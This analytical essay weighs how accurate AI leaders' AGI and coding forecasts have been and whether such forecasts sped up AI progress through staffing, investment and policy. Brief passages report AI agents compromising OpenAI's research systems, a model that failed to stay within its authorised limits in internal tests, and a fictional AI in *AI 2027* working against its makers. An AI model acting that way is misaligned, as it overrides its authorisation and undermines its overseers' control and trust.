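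*AI 2027*, a scenario published by other forecasters in 2025, described month by month how AI might overtake human researchers by the end of 2027. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that numerical measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, progress scheduled for 12 months in the scenario would take 16.

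Scoring by delay also has a weakness, because a forecast that hasn't come true yet has no final delay. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Musk, whose companies also develop AI, expected AI to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025 and of all humans combined by 2030. The first date has passed, and there is no agreed test for when the forecast comes true. Leaving such forecasts out until they come true will make company leaders look more accurate than they are.

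A forecast that missed its date may also have had a purpose other than attracting money. In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, said that AI employees with their own memories, job roles and passwords would begin working inside companies within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) called this "dead wrong" and accused technology executives of exaggerating for financial gain. It also acknowledges that Clinton was warning security staff about unsolved problems. If the warning led them to prepare early, it could have been useful despite the wrong date.

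### Whether the forecasts were too optimistic

A forecast that is earlier than most experts' isn't necessarily optimistic, because the experts may have underestimated what the evidence supported. Todd's figures suggest that many of them did. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel, and he compares its forecasts and his own with the results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
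| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

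Todd expected higher scores on the first two tests than most of the panel did, so the typical forecast was even further off. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

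The choice of questions affects the verdict. AI companies work directly to raise test scores and revenue, so progress on those was likely to be faster than on other measures. Most forecasters expected no large effect on national income or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. He also has an interest in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he reports his own errors in detail, and in his two clear misses on the panel he predicted slower progress than occurred.

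Some outsiders were also more accurate than Todd's panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The median forecasts were also close for a test of AI research skills, but too low for tests of computer use (60%, compared with an actual 72.6%) and hacking skills (20 points too low). Overall, these forecasts don't fit the claim that almost everybody was far too slow.

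Todd blames his own early errors partly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would continue. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Company leaders who assumed the new trend would last turned out to be mostly right. Their forecasts were probably optimistic, but by less than a comparison with experts' forecasts at the time would suggest.

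### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Amodei answered a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and said it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, make it work with other people's code and judge whether its design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as it was bad at those tasks.

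He didn't say whose code he meant, and the forecast does better under some readings than others.

| Reading | Evidence | Result by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All code anywhere | An estimate of about 40% in autumn 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Code at Anthropic | Probably more than half in autumn 2025; over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Missed |
| Code by the keenest users | One Anthropic manager wrote no code himself from about November 2025 | Missed by a few months, for him |

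The estimate for all code is weak because it comes from a chatbot's summary of surveys. The technology news site The Information asked Claude to judge Amodei's forecast of 90%. Claude's answer cited industry surveys, gave Amodei an F, and put AI's share of code in finished products at only 20% to 25%. That figure could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to make the forecast correct.

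Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025, telling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that AI was now writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, applied the forecast only to Anthropic, the more charitable reading, and concluded that it still hadn't come true. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimates that AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff saved to the company's shared files, and a larger share of the scripts they used once and threw away, so the overall share depends heavily on whether those scripts are counted.

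Individual engineers reached higher shares of AI-written code first. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, announced that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). This fits Amodei's forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code within a year, but only for someone whose job is to improve the tool.

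Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. If the share reached 90% by September, the forecast took 18 months to come true, the longest time in Todd's range. Anthropic's figure is plausible, because AI's share of code changes eventually reached about 90% at the software company that told its engineers to double their output.

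The forecast was clearly optimistic about Anthropic's merged code. AI's share of that code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched an early version of Claude Code. Amodei was predicting that it would rise to 90% within months. The launch is a simpler explanation for the later rise than the forecast. Engineers would have had good reasons to use the new tool even if Amodei had never mentioned a date, because their employer sold it and better models kept making it more useful.

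The forecast doesn't seem to have given Anthropic a reason to employ fewer programmers either. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, Amodei says a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many software engineers, and might need more, because each can get more done.

### Why a share of code is easy to raise

A company can raise the reported share of its code that AI writes without doing better research, by telling staff to use AI for everything, counting throwaway scripts, or waiting to publish until the figure looks good. Redwood Research points out that staff at an AI company may use AI as much as possible just to learn how, or to test their own product. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

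METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, considers the possibility that such extra code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. Suppose a team that used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand now writes 800, because managing the AI takes time, and the AI adds 7,200 low-value lines.

| | Before | After, if an AI line is worth 5% of an ordinary line | After, if an AI line is worth 20% |
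|---|---|---|---|
| Lines written by hand | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Lines written by AI | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| AI's share of the code | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Value, in ordinary lines | 1,000 | 1,160 | 2,240 |

AI's share is 90% in both cases, but the team's useful output rises by 16% in one and more than doubles in the other, so the share alone doesn't show how much useful output has risen.

Estimates of the actual gain at Anthropic vary just as widely. In autumn 2025, when AI was probably writing most of the code, staff reported that Claude sped up their work by 20% to 40%. In July 2026, one METR calculation, based on the growth in Anthropic's code, implied a researcher speedup of 2.33 to 2.66 times. METR warned that the true figure could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job, or if researchers write code for fun that doesn't help their research. Anthropic put the gain to its overall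 research and development "well short of" two times. METR's and Anthropic's figures could both be right, since faster researchers still have to wait for experiments and computing power.

The earlier formula describes a forecast that pulls the result towards itself. A company that controls the measure could make that pull very strong. For example, it could announce a share of 90% and then order its staff to reach it. The forecast would be self-fulfilling, but AI might not develop any faster.

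A forecaster has less control over results on an outside benchmark. OpenAI or Anthropic can't raise a score on FrontierMath by telling employees to use AI more often, because the model has to get the answers right. Companies can still train models on similar problems, so a high score may exaggerate how useful a model is in other work. Companies also can't easily raise revenue by instructing employees, because customers decide whether to pay.

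### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic's boldest forecast concerns what Amodei calls powerful AI, which he describes as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could do anything a person can do when working remotely on a computer. It could work alone for days or weeks, and its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

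Anthropic and Amodei expressed very different degrees of confidence in the date, sometimes within the same month.

| Statement | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Could come this early, but might take much longer | 2026 |
| Amodei at the World Economic Forum, early 2025 | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
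| Anthropic's submission to the White House, March 2025 | Could emerge as soon as this | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| Anthropic's post about that submission, March 2025 | "We expect" it | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | 70% to 80% confident | In two to four years, so 2027 to 2029 |

The post attributed its wording to Amodei's essay, but Redwood Research points out that the essay made a weaker claim. The post suggested that powerful AI was likely by early 2027, while the essay said only that it was possible. Powerful AI could fail to arrive by then without contradicting the essay.

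Redwood Research therefore proposed counting the forecast as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of three things: carry out AI research with almost no human help, take over a company's remote scientific work in most fields, or do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood considers the first the easiest to check, at least for people inside AI companies.

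Waiting until 2027 would give people little time to prepare if the forecast were right. Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to estimate what should happen before then. Its estimates apply to engineers who build and test AI systems at an AI company.

| Month | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
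| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do all or nearly all of the engineering |
| February 2027 | AI can do all or nearly all AI research |

In late 2025, the post's author put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row for March. The rows are one researcher's estimates of what Anthropic's forecast required, and Anthropic might have chosen different ones.

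Progress in 2026 seems to have been slower than the table requires but faster than the author expected. METR's higher estimate for July, 2.66 times, is close to the June figure, but it assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. Between January and July, agents at OpenAI still needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, so they were a long way from doing most tasks that take many months alone.

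However, the author had said that existing trends pointed to AI completing three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that this happened in April. The author also expected AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue rate of about $100 billion by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed that figure ten months earlier.

A writer at Redwood Research had considered this outcome in advance. He argued that if progress fell between the two paths, Anthropic should move its forecast for powerful AI later and he should move his own earlier.

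Anthropic used the forecast most clearly in politics. It included the date in its advice to the White House on an AI action plan. In the March 2025 talk, Amodei also used the expected growth in AI's abilities to argue for limits on chip exports to China. If officials acted on the date, they could have sped up or slowed AI progress. But Amodei's case for export limits relied mostly on the claim that a developer with more chips can build a better model, which doesn't depend on a date.

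The effect on Anthropic's own staff may have been smaller. Apart from Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, Redwood Research knew of nobody there who expected powerful AI so soon, although many expected it only somewhat later. If most staff don't believe an official forecast, belief in it can hardly make them work harder.

Anthropic's safety rules, as Amodei described them in 2025, required stricter precautions when tests showed that a model had become more dangerous, whatever the date. For example, the model might have become able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A company with rules like these can be wrong about when powerful AI will arrive and still apply its precautions at the right time, provided its tests detect the danger.

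### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would have an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described these as internal goals and admitted that the dates might be quite wrong. But he also said, as quoted by Redwood Research, "This is currently how we plan and organize."

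This is better evidence that a date affected the work than anything in Anthropic's record, because a person in charge gave the date as a basis for the company's plans. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star". OpenAI was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to build it.

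However, Pachocki was announcing goals that OpenAI already used internally. The company could have organised its work around them just as well if it had kept them secret. Making them public may have added some pressure, since missing them would have been embarrassing, but the public record doesn't show how much.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven had reported much the same description in March, so OpenAI didn't rewrite the definition just before the deadline.

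The definition is still loose. It requires only some of the tasks to take a few days and sets no minimum success rate. Human direction can mean setting the task and leaving, or correcting the agent every hour. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. An outsider could have given a more convincing verdict by choosing the tasks in advance and having researchers outside OpenAI check the results.

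OpenAI's evidence mostly concerned how much its researchers used agents. At the start of the year, the typical researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. Together, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work.

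These figures show a large change in how OpenAI used its computing power, but not that the agents did three times as much useful research as the people. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many of them the agents could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on the wrong approach add as much to the total as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

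The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and the success rate generally rose from January to July. But a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

That figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks and needed help with half of those, they would have completed only 30% on their own. The tasks were also no longer than one working day, while the goal was for tasks of a few days. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, but needing help makes the achievement more modest than the word "researcher" might suggest.

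The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also rose, reaching a record in August. The company warned that the cause could be better agents or its supply of computing power, which had grown a great deal since 2025. A fall in requests for technical help is a little stronger as evidence that agents helped, because extra computing power alone would probably have led to more requests. Some teams that held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments reported lower attendance, and one stopped holding them.

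It is hard to tell how much of this the September date caused. Anthropic's engineers also began handing most of their coding to AI during the same period, though the company had not announced a research intern. That suggests the change would have happened at OpenAI without the date, as agents improved. The date may have led OpenAI to concentrate on research tasks or measure its progress more carefully, but neither effect would mean that the intern arrived earlier.

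OpenAI's 2028 goal, an automated researcher that can help improve both AI and its safety under human supervision, will be a harder test. In the company's September data, planning what to research was still only a tiny part of what agents wrote, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. If OpenAI again defines the goal and judges whether it has been met, it could meet the goal on time without outsiders learning how much faster AI research has become.

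### Release dates and safety checks

In the software studies, tight deadlines often led people to do worse work. At an AI company, the most worrying form of this would be cutting safety tests to keep a release date, which outsiders would find hard to notice. Safety delays are much easier to see, so public examples of them can make companies look more careful than they are.

Amodei gave one such example at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. ChatGPT came out in the meantime, and he thought the delay had real commercial costs. He was explaining how Anthropic differed from OpenAI, so he had a reason to choose a flattering example.

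OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 are a more recent test. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The date for the research intern was less than two months away. OpenAI evidently accepted some delay to its research for safety. However, its published data on the agents' success ended in July, so the pause could hardly have affected that part of its evidence.

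OpenAI announced the intern a day after acknowledging another incident of misalignment, in which an AI system doesn't behave as its developer intended, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki, the chief scientist who had set the dates, was by then warning about the dangers of faster progress and hoping that companies would slow down. He no longer seemed to regard meeting the dates as the only measure of success.

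In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. In this case, the planned date did not lead OpenAI to cut its testing short. But OpenAI had just been through a serious security incident and was under close public scrutiny, so the decision is weak evidence about what it would do under normal circumstances.

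A company can also postpone a model for safety reasons while its research as a whole continues at nearly the same scale. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted the use of an earlier Astra model because of signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the computing power it assigned to reinforcement learning on such models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Based on OpenAI's percentages, the total fell by only about 2%.

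## Forecasts, investment in compute and calls to slow down

Even if forecasts hardly change how hard an AI company's staff work, they could speed up progress by helping the company pay for more compute. For that to happen, a forecast has to change what investors believe and lead them to invest more. The extra money then has to buy compute that nobody would otherwise have bought, and that compute has to produce better AI sooner.

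### How much companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. As of spring 2026, the same count showed that they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, much of it on AI data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) records how the four companies changed their 2026 spending plans during the year.

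| Company | January plan, in $ billions | October plan, in $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| All four | At least 640 | 720–740 |

The companies had made almost all of these increases by July.

Until recently, these companies could pay for their data centres from their own profits, so their executives' beliefs probably mattered more than those of outside investors. That has started to change. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of the same four companies and Oracle. From January to September 2026, they spent $556.9 billion on capital investment, $14 billion more than the cash their businesses generated. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over.

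Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion from investors by selling new shares, and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. If forecasts affect AI progress by persuading outside investors, they could influence these companies more from now on than they did in 2024 or 2025.

### What investors heard and how they reacted

AI companies make optimistic claims to investors. In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic effectively put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of knowledge work done worldwide in 2025. Musk's SpaceX had claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion when it sold shares earlier in the year.

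These estimates give the size of a market but no date by which AI must be able to do the work. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Someone who buys the shares is therefore betting partly on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

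Investors also paid close attention to ordinary financial results. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that in October some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. Technology shares were falling at the time, which may explain part of the cut.

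Large technology companies' results had a similar effect. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell by 13%, cutting its market value by almost $500 billion, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Search advertising had grown more slowly, and Alphabet still planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026. A fund manager quoted in The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) said investors were wondering how the spending would pay off.

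Yet on 19 November Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50, a third above the $83 offering price. The company and its selling shareholders raised $107.3 billion, including a private sale to business partners, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two months earlier, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. If investors had cared mainly about getting powerful AI as early as possible, his call should have made the shares harder to sell. But they may have doubted that a slowdown would happen.

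None of this measures how much a dated forecast changes investors' beliefs. Economists could try to estimate the effect by comparing share prices just before and after a chief executive gives an unexpected date. It would be hard to isolate, because chief executives often talk about the future while announcing a new product or publishing results.

### Sales as a rival explanation

Investors may have been responding to what AI could already do and to sales that were attractive even without a forecast of AGI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

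Anthropic's sales explain its compute spending much better in 2026 than in early 2025. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost the company 251% of its revenue in early 2025. Investors had to cover the difference, which they would do only if they expected much higher revenue later. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure had fallen to 48%, though it rose to 58% in the third.

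Anthropic's long-term contracts still depend on some kind of forecast. By November 2026 it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Without growth, a year's revenue wouldn't cover the $70.7 billion.

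But Anthropic's revenue had just grown by 47% in one quarter, and much slower growth would be enough to cover those payments. Many of the later payments run until 2045. If Anthropic spread the remaining $830 billion evenly over about 18 years, it would pay roughly $46 billion a year, less than its current revenue. Anthropic could justify the contracts by expecting customers to keep buying, even if it didn't expect AGI to arrive in 2027.

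Forecasts may have influenced the customers too. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies. None of them planned to cut their AI budget and 73% expected to raise it, although many thought a payoff was years away. The software company that told its engineers to double their output also relied on gains that industry leaders had promised. Forecasts could therefore have produced some of the revenue that seems to be an alternative explanation for the investment.

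Any company that builds a data centre has to predict demand, since it must order chips and electricity well before it can sell anything. People disagree about whether public forecasts of AGI added much to the sales forecasts these companies would have made anyway. Revenue and cloud growth were strong enough in 2026 to explain most of that year's spending, but they can't explain why investors covered Anthropic's losses in early 2025.

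### Money that has not yet become compute

Extra capital doesn't speed up AI until it is spent. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, and at the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its compute and infrastructure cost about $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, so it could have paid for several years of these costs at that rate without new investors. A large reserve may still have helped, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a company that can clearly pay.

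Suppliers can also limit how much compute companies add. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Google could not meet demand for its data centres. When every company is trying to buy the same chips, part of any extra spending goes to higher prices, and one developer may get more chips only because another gets fewer.

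A developer must also divide its compute between research and customers. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that companies largely determine the supply of compute years in advance, so better AI increases the demand for a fixed stock of chips. If a new agent can work for twice as long as the old one and people use it twice as often, it needs four times as much compute, unless its developer makes it more efficient. The Business Times reports that Meta's new AI app, Muse, has turned out to need a great deal of compute. Developers may end up spending the money that a forecast attracts on serving customers instead of training the next model.

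### How much time extra compute saves

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company that multiplies its training compute by k reaches any given level of compute ln k / ln 5 years earlier. With 10% more compute (k = 1.1), it reaches that level 0.059 years, or about 22 days, earlier.

The table gives the gain for larger additions, and for a slower trend in which compute doubles each year. The second column gives the share of all training compute that would have to result from a forecast.

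| Extra training compute | Share of the new total due to the forecast | Time saved if compute grows fivefold a year | Time saved if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 22 days | 50 days |
| 50% | 33% | 3 months | 7 months |
| 100% | 50% | 5 months | 12 months |
| 400% | 80% | 12 months | 28 months |

Even if half of all training compute existed only because of optimistic forecasts, each level of compute would have arrived just five months early. The gain is small because training compute has been growing so fast. Extra compute would save more time if growth slowed, which could happen if companies begin to run short of money or electricity.

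The effect is larger if a forecast causes a lasting increase in the growth rate. Suppose training compute grows 5.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers then take about two months less to reach a level that would have taken them three years, and the gain keeps increasing for as long as the faster growth lasts. Forecasts would have had a much larger effect still if they had started the whole trend, because the table's figures are based on a trend that already exists.

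Supply limits reduce the gain. If 10% more money buys only 5% more chips because prices rise, the time saved falls from 22 days to 11.

If new methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and having 10% more chips brings the date forward by only 13 days. But researchers find many of these methods by running experiments, so extra compute could also help them find new ones sooner. The formula gives the date a certain amount of compute becomes available, and the ability may arrive earlier or later.

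### If investors lose confidence

If a forecast later disappoints investors, the resulting delay could be longer than the time the forecast saved. Suppose a forecast raises training compute by 50%, which saves three months. Investors then lose patience, and for one year compute only doubles instead of growing fivefold. At the end of that year, developers have 40% of the compute they would otherwise have had, and at the old growth rate they need almost seven months to make up the difference. In this example, the forecast would slow progress on average if the chance of such a disappointment were above about 44%.

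Earlier AI researchers lost funding after failed promises, and Beaudry and Willems found that recessions became more likely after over-optimistic growth forecasts. Investors in AI were uneasy by late 2026. In a November Bank of America survey reported by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest AI data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020.

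The fund managers were worried about cash and returns, so a broken promise about AGI doesn't seem to have caused their concern. The companies had also mostly kept to their plans. Kitson (2026) reports in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all indicated they would continue to spend heavily on data centres and chips. A drop in share prices may take a year or more to reduce the supply of compute, since the companies have already signed contracts for much of it.

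### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

Forecasts can also change how governments, rivals and the public behave. Two of the most widely read forecasts came from people who had left OpenAI and wanted to influence how others prepared for AGI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. He extrapolated the growth in compute and the improvement in training methods, and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that AI systems could then do AI research and soon produce far more capable systems. He urged American laboratories to protect their work from Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to take charge of AGI development before the end of the decade.

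Aschenbrenner also started an investment firm based on his view of AGI, so at least some investors have invested on the strength of the forecast. This is rare direct evidence that a forecast can attract capital. It is weaker evidence that forecasts increase investment in compute, because a fund that buys existing shares pays the previous owners, not the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company whose AI agents take over more and more of its research, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. The company then finds signs that its best system is working against it. In one ending, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and regains control, but a small group of people ends up with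 enormous power.

Many readers complained that publishing a scenario like this could make it come true. *Hyperstition*, a blog post about the reaction, quotes Saffron Huang, whom it identifies as an Anthropic employee. She called the attempt at accurate prediction "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In her view, the authors made frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and hid the assumptions and decisions that could change them. Governments have less reason to seek an agreement if they think a race is inevitable.

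When they published the scenario, the authors wrote that it was a prediction, not a recommendation. They hoped it would start a debate about how to reach a better future, and they invited readers to argue with it. The ending in which the company slows down also counts against the complaint, because it shows readers a decision that changes the result. Defenders add that anyone who expects AGI soon should say so publicly, so that other people can prepare and can later hold the forecaster to the prediction.

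*Hyperstition* describes a friend of the author who said aloud every day that he would buy a local mansion, and eventually did. It explains that he was persuading himself and his family, the people he needed to persuade. By the same reasoning, *AI 2027* would be most likely to fulfil itself if it persuaded the heads of AI companies and their funders to move faster.

Those people hardly needed persuading. Anthropic had told the White House in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out, that powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or 2027. Officials and the public were more likely to learn something new from the scenario, and could have reacted by supporting a race or demanding limits.

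The blog post also says that AI systems might learn from predictions about them, because developers train the systems on what people write. If so, a story about an AI that deceives its makers could make such deception more likely. This would affect how AI behaves more than when it arrives. The author doubts that anyone could keep such writing out of the training data.

### Warnings that may have helped the race

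Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent AGI achieved the opposite of what they wanted by giving AI companies free publicity. Investors made those companies rich on the promise of AGI, and the White House came to regard language models as essential to national survival.

Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones that attack without human control. Hegseth reacted angrily, and the Pentagon made an agreement with OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because he had heard that AI would change the world. If so, the warnings encouraged a government to use AI sooner and with fewer limits.

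The events Marcus describes could have had other causes. Armed forces want tools for analysing intelligence or writing software whether or not AGI is near. Hegseth may have been angry that a supplier was trying to set conditions. Company leaders were also making predictions at least as bold, with much more money to publicise them, so it is hard to tell how much difference the people warning of danger made.

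His argument also assumes that the forecasts were far too early. He wrote in 2025 that a timeline of two or three years for AGI wasn't remotely credible. But company leaders' forecasts on narrower questions were more accurate than he expected, and officials may have been reacting partly to real progress. He is more convincing when he warns that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a later, correct warning and be unprepared when AGI does arrive.

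### Resistance to fast progress

Leicht expects fast AI progress to create resistance that slows it down. His argument is about the speed of AI development rather than forecasts of it, but it implies that if a forecast did speed up the work, the extra speed would create resistance too.

Part of the resistance comes from inside the companies. A laboratory with a popular product has to hire people for sales, legal work and reliability, and Leicht thinks the resulting bureaucracy makes the laboratory less inventive. He considers this the weakest of his three effects, which also include competition between customers and researchers for compute.

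The remaining effect is a public backlash, which he expects to be worse when change is fast. He compares weaving, where the sudden arrival of machines led to violent uprisings, with farming, where mechanisation was slower and people had time to find other work. Politicians who see voters losing jobs to AI would have good reason to restrict it, even during a race with China.

Leicht accepts that companies might avoid some of this if AI automates research so well that progress no longer depends much on scarce compute, or if they stop releasing their best models to the public. He doubts secrecy would work for long, because investors and governments will want to see results before they pay for ever larger data centres.

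By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. Anthropic spent a larger share of its revenue on compute in the third quarter than in the second, but its revenue also kept growing, which gave it more money to buy chips. Leicht's model does not clearly account for this second effect, in which selling AI pays for more research. Opponents had also begun to sue. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause a catastrophe.

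A forecast could bring such opposition forward. If people hear in 2025 that AI will take their jobs by 2027, they can start to campaign before they lose any work. But they can also use that time to retrain, and governments can use it to prepare support for them, which might weaken the backlash when the change comes.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expected models to reach critical levels of ability soon unless developers slowed down. He argued that the danger would fall greatly if a slowdown "bought us even an extra year or two" and researchers used the time to make AI safer. Employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

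In 2025 Amodei used a forecast of fast progress to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and in 2026 he used one to argue that his own industry should slow down. If he succeeded, the effect would be much larger than any that extra investment is likely to have had. For example, if developers cut the growth in training compute from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, one year of growth would take two years. That one-year delay would be four times the three months that 50% more compute saves.

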